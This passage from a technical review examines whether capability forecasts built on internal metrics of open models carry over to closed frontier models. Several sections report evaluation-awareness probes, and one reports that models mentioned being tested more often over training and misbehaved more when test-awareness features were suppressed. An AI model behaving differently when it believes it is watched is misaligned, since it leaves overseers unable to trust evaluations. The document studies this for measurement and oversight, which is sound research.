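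Part of that fall comes from a stricter test, since the ten nearest items among 15 million are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand. The size of the fall also depends on which models are compared. When Shi and colleagues went from 256 to 16,384 images, the median score of vision–language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Scores for pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed hardly changed, and scores for pairs of different vision models fell by an intermediate amount. The experiment did not include pairs of language models with different recipes, which would matter most to a forecaster.

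Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean*, suspected the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy. They tested 21 language models, including Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek models. With detailed captions written by people, mKNN correlated at 0.66 with MMLU scores, both before and after calibration, compared with 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions. When they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, the correlation was still 0.59, so length was not the main reason for the difference.

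The convergence trend therefore extends to newer open models, at least with clean captions. It is too loose for precise forecasts, since a correlation of 0.66 reduces the typical error by only a quarter relative to predicting the average MMLU score for every model. Herbst and colleagues also found no significant correlation with GSM8K, so a scale of this kind might be of little use for forecasting mathematical ability. All their experiments fit on one 80-gigabyte GPU, so this pool also excludes the largest open models.

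### Noise in the captions

A caption mentions only part of a scene, and two people will describe the same scene differently. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, used several captions per scene to separate this noise from real similarity:

observed CKA = corrected CKA × image reliability × text reliability

Text reliability is close to 1 if a model gives similar vectors to different descriptions of the same scene, and close to 0 if the wording affects the vectors more than the scene does. The table compares four language models with DINOv2 on 5,000 video clips.

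| Model | Parameters | Observed CKA | Text reliability | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 22 million | 0.268 | 0.577 | 0.516 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.171 | 0.350 | 0.546 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.139 | 0.295 | 0.524 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 7.1 billion | 0.075 | 0.240 | 0.350 |

The smallest model had the highest observed similarity by a wide margin. Its developers trained it to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, so differences in wording affected it less. After correction it fell behind Pythia and Qwen, though on a set of photographs it fell behind only Pythia and stayed slightly ahead of Qwen, 0.650 to 0.642. The correction seems sound on the clips, where estimates from two captions predicted the similarity observed with 6 to 18 captions to within 0.004 on average. In a similar check on the photographs, the error exceeded the tolerance Kutlu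 had set in advance.

The model families still differed after the correction for noise. On the clips, even the smallest Pythia model, with 160 million parameters, had a higher corrected CKA than Qwen2.5-7B (0.548 against 0.524). On the photographs, the two families had nearly the same corrected CKA. A forecaster who used corrected CKA would still need to know the model's family, and the effect of family would depend on the set of images.

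### Rewriting a network without changing it

Some metrics also depend on the coordinates a network uses to store its hidden vectors. Rotating all the hidden vectors and adjusting the neighbouring weight matrices to compensate leaves every output unchanged, so a metric that changes under this rotation is not a property of what the model computes.

*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) tested parallel analysis, a common way of counting the dimensions that hidden vectors occupy. Parallel analysis shuffles each coordinate separately across tokens, which destroys the correlations between coordinates, and counts the directions in which the real data vary more than the shuffled data. Suppose the vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 9 and 1. Shuffling doesn't change the variance in any direction, so the count is 0. If the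 vectors are rotated by 45 degrees, each coordinate has a variance of 5, and shuffling leaves a variance of about 5 in every direction. The real data still have a variance of 9 in one direction, so the count is 1.

In a controlled test on four small open models, rotation changed 1,141 of 1,200 such counts. The typical change was only about 2 on a count of 39, but the changes altered about a quarter of the yes-or-no decisions that Karasan based on the resulting scores. Repeating the analysis with new random shuffles and no rotation altered none of the decisions.

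The correction by Gröger and colleagues avoids this problem because it shuffles whole vectors between inputs. Rotation also leaves CKA, mKNN, representation dispersion and RankMe unchanged, since they depend only on inner products between hidden vectors. It doesn't change the effective rank of the unembedding matrix either, but other rewrites of the model can. Language models usually multiply each coordinate by a learned gain just before that matrix, and moving the gains into the matrix can change its effective rank without changing any output. If the matrix has two equal singular values and the gains are 1 and 10, its effective rank drops from 2 to about 1.4. Researchers who compare this metric across model families should therefore treat the gains the same way for every model.

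### From convergence to closed models

None of these corrections removes the training recipe's effect on what a network learns. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of simple linear networks that compress and reconstruct their input. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, none of 48 pairs agreed on distances or neighbours to within the set tolerance, however much data they had. With weight decay and enough data, the pairs agreed reliably. In more realistic image networks, neighbour lists agreed in all 96 pairs even without weight decay, once the training set was large enough. This is some evidence that neighbour relations depend less on the recipe than distances do.

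Training can also matter more than scale. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that models trained with a different method aligned more closely than language models with 70 billion parameters. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) examined four language models and found that shared statistics in the training data explained their similarities better than a universal representation did, though it leaves the question open. If shared data are the main cause, closed models resemble open ones only to the extent that their training data overlap, and outsiders can't check that overlap.

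Comparisons between language models give forecasters their most favourable evidence. Kutlu found a median corrected CKA of 0.87 on the photographs and 0.76 on the clips across 120 pairs, and medians of 0.95 and 0.93 within families. Open language models are much more like each other than like vision models, and closed models probably belong to the same broad group because they also learn by predicting text. However, the gap between families is still large enough to shift a scale.

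Open and closed models could agree perfectly on neighbours and still fail the transport condition, which requires a given metric value to imply the same capability in both. Suppose the cosine distances between three texts are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in an open model, and exactly half that in a closed one. The neighbours and the ratios of distances are the same in both models, so mKNN and CKA would both be 1. But representation dispersion is 0.30 in the open model and 0.15 in the closed one, so a scale based on dispersion would give them different forecasts even if they were equally capable.

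If convergence were complete, all capable models would have identical geometry, and any metric based on it would have the same value in all of them. Such a metric could not account for differences in their capability. A capability scale therefore has to rely on whatever has not converged, which training recipes are also most likely to affect.

The neighbour result therefore gives modest support for carrying over a scale built on neighbour relations, and very little for one built on dispersion or effective rank. Testing even the first kind on a closed model would require that model's activations. An outsider can calculate the chance level of mKNN from k and n alone, but needs the hidden vectors to calculate the score. For CKA, the chance level also depends on how many directions the closed model's vectors use, so only its developer could calibrate the result.

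## Testing the scale on closed models

The most direct way to test whether a scale carries over to closed models is to fit it on open models, apply it to a closed one and check the forecast against the result. Researchers have done something close to this with scales built on test scores, which anyone can collect through an interface, but only a closed model's developer can measure its internal metrics. A few developers have published such measurements, which are the best available evidence on whether closed models follow the same curves as open ones.

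### Forecasting GPT-4 from weaker models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used ordinary benchmark scores where other forecasters use training compute or an internal metric. They collected the scores of 77 open base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks and looked for weighted sums of the scores that captured most of the differences between models. Three such sums accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80 per cent. If S stands for a model's values on these three sums, its score on some harder task is

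y = h · σ(β·S + α)

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, h is a ceiling between 0.8 and 1, and β and α come from the fit.

The method assumes that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into S. If so, two models with the same S should do equally well on the harder task, whoever trained them, which is the transport condition with S as the metric.

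Ruan and colleagues tested the scale on two benchmarks of how well models act as agents, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They held out the top 10 per cent of models on each, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The curves accurately predicted the held-out models' scores, even though they were fitted to much weaker models. Ruan and colleagues could not have made this forecast from training compute, because only the companies that developed GPT-4 and Claude 2 knew how much compute they had used.

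This result is encouraging, but it rests on three predictions about two closed models. Ruan and colleagues divided the models by performance, not openness, and their collection mixed open and closed models, so the test is better evidence about extrapolating to stronger models than about moving from open to closed ones. The task was also easier than forecasting from internals, because GPT-4's S came partly from its HumanEval score, and programming ability was an important predictor of agent performance.

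They also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 newer models. The forecasts held up well on the tasks they report, including for Llama 3.1 405B, even though some of the curves were fitted only to models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B. Publishing the formulas first kept them from choosing one afterward because it happened to match the results, and forecasters who use internal metrics could easily do the same.

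### Whether the relation lasts

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested whether a related kind of scale holds over time. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that 98 per cent of models do not exceed. They fitted this boundary on the open models of one period, then measured the share of models from the next period that scored at or below it. If the boundary still held, that share would again be 98 per cent.

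The test covered three pairs of consecutive periods between mid-2022 and March 2025. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models at or below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, newer models exceeded the boundary more often than expected. The average error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The test is fairly lenient, since even the flat line had a small error.

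Zhang and colleagues then evaluated 2,400 more open models released between April 2024 and March 2026, including gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The older boundary still lay above the best scores on most tasks. The main exception was again mathematics, where models with a lot of compute scored above it.

The relation changed more over longer spans. In a separate fit on model size and release date, the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model on the mathematics problems rose from 0.03 at the start of the data to 0.94 at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test on which the relation had been stable from one period to the next, the boundary rose from 0.15 to 0.52. Part of the rise may be due to newer models using more training compute at the same size. But a forecaster who knew only a model's size would have been badly wrong on both tests.

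The same study also examined closed frontier models whose compute is known, using their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. An S-shaped curve fitted these scores about as well as a more flexible one. However, Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to the frontier models themselves. Open and closed models can both follow S-shaped curves that lie far apart, so the result supports carrying over the shape of a scale from open models to closed ones, but not its level or slope. Anyone with public scores and compute estimates could test whether those carry over too, by fitting the curve to open models alone and then predicting the scores of closed ones.

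### Half of the measurement

A forecaster can measure the behavioural score y for a closed model, but not the internal metric m. *EvalDetectBench* asked 12 models whether transcripts came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Outsiders therefore know roughly how well these closed models recognise tests, but Claude Opus 4.6 could have almost any probe AUROC, so they can't tell whether it lies on the open models' curve.

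Forecasts based on size are not much easier to check, because developers rarely disclose size. Even if they did, researchers could not tell from a wrong forecast whether the error was in predicting the metric from size or in predicting behaviour from the metric. Researchers have inferred a few architectural quantities of closed models, such as the length of the hidden vectors, from the outputs of their interfaces, but this does not give them the activations a probe needs.

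Even when a developer publishes an internal measurement, outsiders can't simply compare it with their own. *EvalDetectBench* shows that this difficulty arises even with measurements of behaviour. When each model judged transcripts from several others, the identity of the model that had written the ordinary transcripts explained 11 per cent of the variance in the judgements. Asking every model the same fixed questions understated some AUROCs by up to 0.08, which is larger than many of the differences between open models that forecasters try to explain. A fair comparison requires the same prompts, probe-building method and scoring rule on both sides.

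### OpenAI's autoencoders

OpenAI has come closest to publishing a matched pair of internal measurements. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of GPT-4 and of GPT-2 small, whose weights are public. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each hidden vector x as a combination of a few items from a long learned list:

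z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), and then x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. Researchers hope the remaining entries, called latents, correspond to concepts the model uses.

Autoencoders with more latents needed more training tokens before they stopped improving. For n latents, the number of tokens grew roughly as n^0.60 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, so a tenfold increase in latents required 4.0 times as many tokens in GPT-2 and 4.5 times as many in GPT-4. This difference is small given how far apart the two models are in size and age. Gao and colleagues also report qualitatively similar results wherever they tested both kinds of model. However, they took the activations from slightly different relative depths, three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 and five-sixths of the way through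 GPT-4.

The similarity gives some support to the view that closed models are not unusual internally. It doesn't validate a forecast, because these exponents describe how hard it is to train an autoencoder, and nobody has linked them to a capability. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models in the GPT-4 series needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. Forecasters want trends like this across sizes within a closed family, but the number of latents needed also has no known relation to behaviour.

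Outsiders could extend the comparison without OpenAI's help. The paper gives a fitted formula for the reconstruction error on GPT-4 as a function of n and k, and OpenAI released the training code. They could fit the same formula to large open models and compare the constants, but they would need to choose the error measure carefully. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 left 0.7 per cent of the total variance unexplained, but 14.9 per cent of the variance in what the paper calls content. If a few very large activations dominate the total in one model and not in another, the two models' scores could differ for reasons that have little to do with what the models have learned.

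### Google's probes

Google DeepMind uses probes in its product as well as publishing results about them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect attempts to misuse Gemini for cyberattacks. The main difficulty was that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, and making them generalise broadly required both new probe designs and more varied training data. Most of the published scales for open models rest on short prompts, so they may also fail on the long agentic sessions in which people now use frontier models.

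Google also develops the open-weight Gemma models, so it could make a matched comparison by building the same probes on Gemma and testing them on the same prompts.

### Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes three probes for evaluation awareness. Like those in the open-weight studies, each probe is built from the difference between activations on contrasting prompts. One contrasts a prompt about an AI "undergoing testing" with a prompt about an AI having a conversation. The other two concern being monitored and behaving differently when observed. Anthropic then calculated an AUROC, which here is how often a transcript from its safety audits scored higher than a real session in which its own staff used Claude for coding.

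The probes distinguished fully simulated audits from real sessions best. They could not distinguish audits built from real sessions from the sessions themselves. Anthropic gives the AUROCs only in a chart and did not test any open model, so the comparison with open-weight results has to be one of methods:

| | Prompts compared | How each text gets its score |
|---|---|---|
| Manek | Public benchmark (SAD) | Average over the prompt's tokens |
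| Heidari and colleagues | Public honesty test against real chats | Last token |
| Anthropic | Private audits against private coding sessions | Highest of 300 sampled tokens, averaged over three probes |

The scoring rule alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose one transcript has one token that scores 5 and 299 that score 0, while every token in another scores 1. The first transcript ranks higher by the maximum, 5 to 1, but the second does by the average, 1 to 0.02. An AUROC of 0.80 under Anthropic's rule and 0.80 under Manek's would therefore not mean the same thing.

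Anthropic made one matched comparison, between two of its own models. According to the probes, Sonnet 5 and the more capable Claude Mythos 5 were about equally aware of the audits. But Sonnet 5 was worse at recognising audits when asked how realistic the transcripts were. A scale that predicts this behaviour from the probe score would have given both models the same forecast and been wrong about at least one. The comparison used a lightweight version of Anthropic's tests and only two models, but it suggests that the weak link between probe score and behaviour in Manek's open models also occurs in closed models.

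Anthropic now does this kind of work routinely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a long section on model internals, including experiments that suppress the representation of being tested, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors has another. Anthropic also used attribution graphs, which trace how internal features contribute to an output, in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The main obstacle to a matched comparison is now that closed developers measure internals with their own prompts. No public study seems to have compared the same probe on a closed frontier model and a range of open ones.

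### Models that could serve as a bridge

Some companies that keep their best models closed also release smaller open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma. These releases offer a rough check on whether closed developers' training methods produce unusual internals. Nayan and colleagues probed ten Gemma variants, six Llama variants and four Phi-4 variants for evaluation awareness. The best-layer AUROCs averaged 0.730 for Gemma, 0.733 for Llama and 0.761 for Phi-4. The Gemma and Llama averages are almost identical, even though Google kept its best models for Gemini while Meta released Llama as its main line of models at the time.

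The check is not very sensitive. The Llama values run from 0.595 to 0.860, so the check could easily have missed a true difference of 0.08 between Gemma and Llama. Gemma may also resemble other small open models more than it resembles Gemini. The gpt-oss models provide even less evidence, because the evaluation-awareness law included only one of them.

Such models would be more useful as a bridge between two sets of measurements. Suppose that a developer will not share its test transcripts but measures two open models with them and gets AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.90. Outsiders using public prompts get 0.70 and 0.75 for the same two models. The conversion is then

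public AUROC = 0.30 + 0.5 × private AUROC

and a closed model with a private AUROC of 0.94 would have a public one of about 0.77. The numbers are invented, and the conversion assumes that the two sets of prompts are related in the same way in the closed model. But it would let outsiders place a closed model on their own curve without seeing a single private transcript. More than two bridging models would show how much the conversion varies.

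Researchers can also test the scale directly on a closed model if its developer later publishes the weights. xAI published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025. The Grok-1 release was a base model, without the later training that had made it a chatbot, so a probe would measure a somewhat different model from the one people had used. Neither Manek nor Nayan and colleagues probed a Grok model. Doing so would be expensive but would not require anyone's permission.

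Outside evaluators sometimes see more than the public does, though usually not activations. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI in which Apollo could read the reasoning that OpenAI's model o3 writes before it answers. In checkpoints from a related training run, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. This count of written remarks is valuable evidence about behaviour, but it doesn't provide an internal metric to plot that behaviour against.

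The same talk describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned evaluation less often and misbehaved more. Hobbhahn considers this consistent with a causal link but notes that questions about causality remain. *EvalDetectBench* cites two studies by other groups that also changed models' behaviour by altering such directions. If the link is causal in both open and closed models, a scale based on this representation is more likely to carry over.

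### What one published point would add

In the earlier example with recipes A and B, the score rose by 50 points per unit of the metric within each recipe, but outsiders did not know the level of a closed model's line. One published measurement from the closed family would supply it. Suppose a developer reports that one of its models has m = 0.6 and scores 62. If the slope of 50 holds for this recipe too, the line is

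y = 62 + 50 × (m − 0.6) = 32 + 50m

and a later model from the same family with m = 0.8 should score 72. Without this anchor point, the forecast was "45 or 80".

The closer the anchor is to the target, the less the slope affects the forecast. If the true slope could be anything from 30 to 70, the forecast at m = 0.8 ranges from 68 to 76. With an anchor at m = 0.3, that range would be 20 points wide instead of 8. An old, weak model is therefore a poor anchor for a new, strong one, even within the same family.

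A second data point tests the slope if the two are far enough apart in m. If individual models scatter around their family's line by 3 points, the slope calculated from two models that differ by 0.1 in m has a standard error of 42, which is too large to distinguish a slope of 50 from zero. If the models differ by 0.4, the standard error is 11.

Scatter also limits what a single anchor can do for the level. As in the earlier calculation of family effects, suppose that models scatter around the open curve with a standard deviation of 10 points and that ρ is the correlation within families. With n anchors from the target's family, the standard deviation of the forecast error is

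10 × √(1 − nρ² / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

| Correlation within families (ρ) | No anchor | One anchor | Two anchors | Four anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

At a correlation ρ of 0.6 or 0.9, the first anchor gives most of the benefit that four would, so one good measurement is worth requesting even if a developer won't provide more. At 0.3, even four anchors reduce the error by only a tenth, so anchors help little unless related models deviate from the curve together. Outsiders can estimate ρ from open families before asking developers for anything. If ρ is 0.3, a better metric would help them more than disclosure.

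### Evidence from 485 pretrained models

Forecasters already borrow a slope from one family and a level from another when they predict training loss. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected the losses of 485 pretrained models from more than 40 families. They used the standard formula

loss = e^E + e^A / (parameters)^α + e^B / (tokens)^β

in which A and α control the effect of model size. All five constants differed a great deal between families. Choshen and colleagues then took A and α from earlier work on other models and estimated the remaining three from a single model in the target family.

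Borrowing constants often worked. For OLMo, they predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model from the checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter one with an error of less than 1 per cent. They consider 4 per cent about the best that such laws typically achieve, because retraining the same model from a different random start can change its loss by up to 3.5 per cent. For OPT, a family that Meta released in 2022, the error for the 175-billion-parameter model was much larger, but it fell as the anchor got closer in size, from 37 per cent with an 8.7-billion-parameter anchor to 25 per cent with 13 billion and 15 per cent with 30 billion. The method failed for T5-Pile, the only family with a substantially different architecture (an encoder and a decoder). Borrowed constants are therefore riskier for a closed model whose design may be unusual.

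An anchor for an internal metric would be harder to use than one for loss. Choshen and colleagues had many checkpoints from each anchor model's training run, enough to trace a curve, whereas a developer might publish only one value for a finished model. Loss is also unusually regular. In the most relevant evidence on internal metrics, the slopes that Wu and Wei found for probe error varied widely between model families. Starting from a published error of 0.10, those slopes imply an error of 0.076 to 0.093 for a closed model twice as large. This range is narrow enough to be useful, but it widens with every further doubling.

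A developer has to release little for its models to be included in the collection, which has GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher even though their weights never became public. Choshen and colleagues could include such families because papers had reported their losses, in some cases only in charts.

### Why developers might refuse

Developers have good reasons to withhold internal measurements. Activations could help a rival copy a model. Anthropic already uses classifiers on Fable 5 to detect attempts at distillation and requests for help with building frontier models. It says it worries about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. Realistic test transcripts may contain the private work of staff or customers. Published prompts can also end up in the training data of later models, which might then recognise them. Developers may also withhold measurements because they expect an embarrassing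 result.

Most of these reasons apply to activations and transcripts but hardly at all to a single AUROC. The 203 contrasting pairs and the SAD prompts used in Manek's protocol are already public, so a developer could run the protocol on its own model and publish the resulting AUROC, which could be plotted directly on the open-weight curve. However, a recent model may have seen SAD in training, so it would be better to use new prompts that are shared privately with the developer and published later.

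If even the metric m is too sensitive to publish, the developer could publish only the forecast error, y − f(m). Outsiders would fix the curve f in advance, and the developer would then measure m and calculate the error. This would test the scale directly while revealing very little about the model. Outsiders would have to trust the developer's calculation unless an independent evaluator repeated the measurement on the developer's servers.

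A developer that prefers its own prompts would also need to run them on some open models, but not many. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 of 47 models, selected by whole families to minimise the expected prediction error, gave nearly the same curves as the full set.

Voluntary disclosure is also subject to selection bias. If developers publish a comparison only when it looks good, the published errors will be smaller than the typical error, and outsiders will trust the scale too much. Anthropic publishes a system card with every major model, so a commitment to include the same measurement in each one would remove most of its discretion over what to publish.

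### What a retired model can show

Retired models are the most realistic place to start, because their internals have lost most of their commercial value. Outsiders already have test scores for these models from when they were closed. A researcher could fit a curve to the open models of that time, register a forecast, and then ask the developer to measure the retired model or release its weights.

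If the forecast failed badly on an older closed model, there would be little reason to trust the scale on newer ones. A success would be weaker evidence, because training methods change. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that some relations hold for a while, whereas others, like those for mathematics, change quickly. Developers might also choose to release the retired models they consider least dangerous, which would bring back selection on capability.

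Several retired models would allow a rough calculation. Suppose that outsiders have tested a scale on k closed models, and that the next closed model is no more likely than any of the others to be an outlier. The chance that its forecast misses by more than all the previous ones is then

1 / (k + 1)

With four retired models, the chance that the next model's miss exceeds the largest so far is 20 per cent. Lowering that chance to 5 per cent would take 19 retired models. The largest miss so far could then serve as the margin δ around a forecast. It would be a better basis than the spread among open families because it comes from closed models. A substantially new training method would break the assumption behind the calculation, so a developer that adopted one would have to supply a new measurement.
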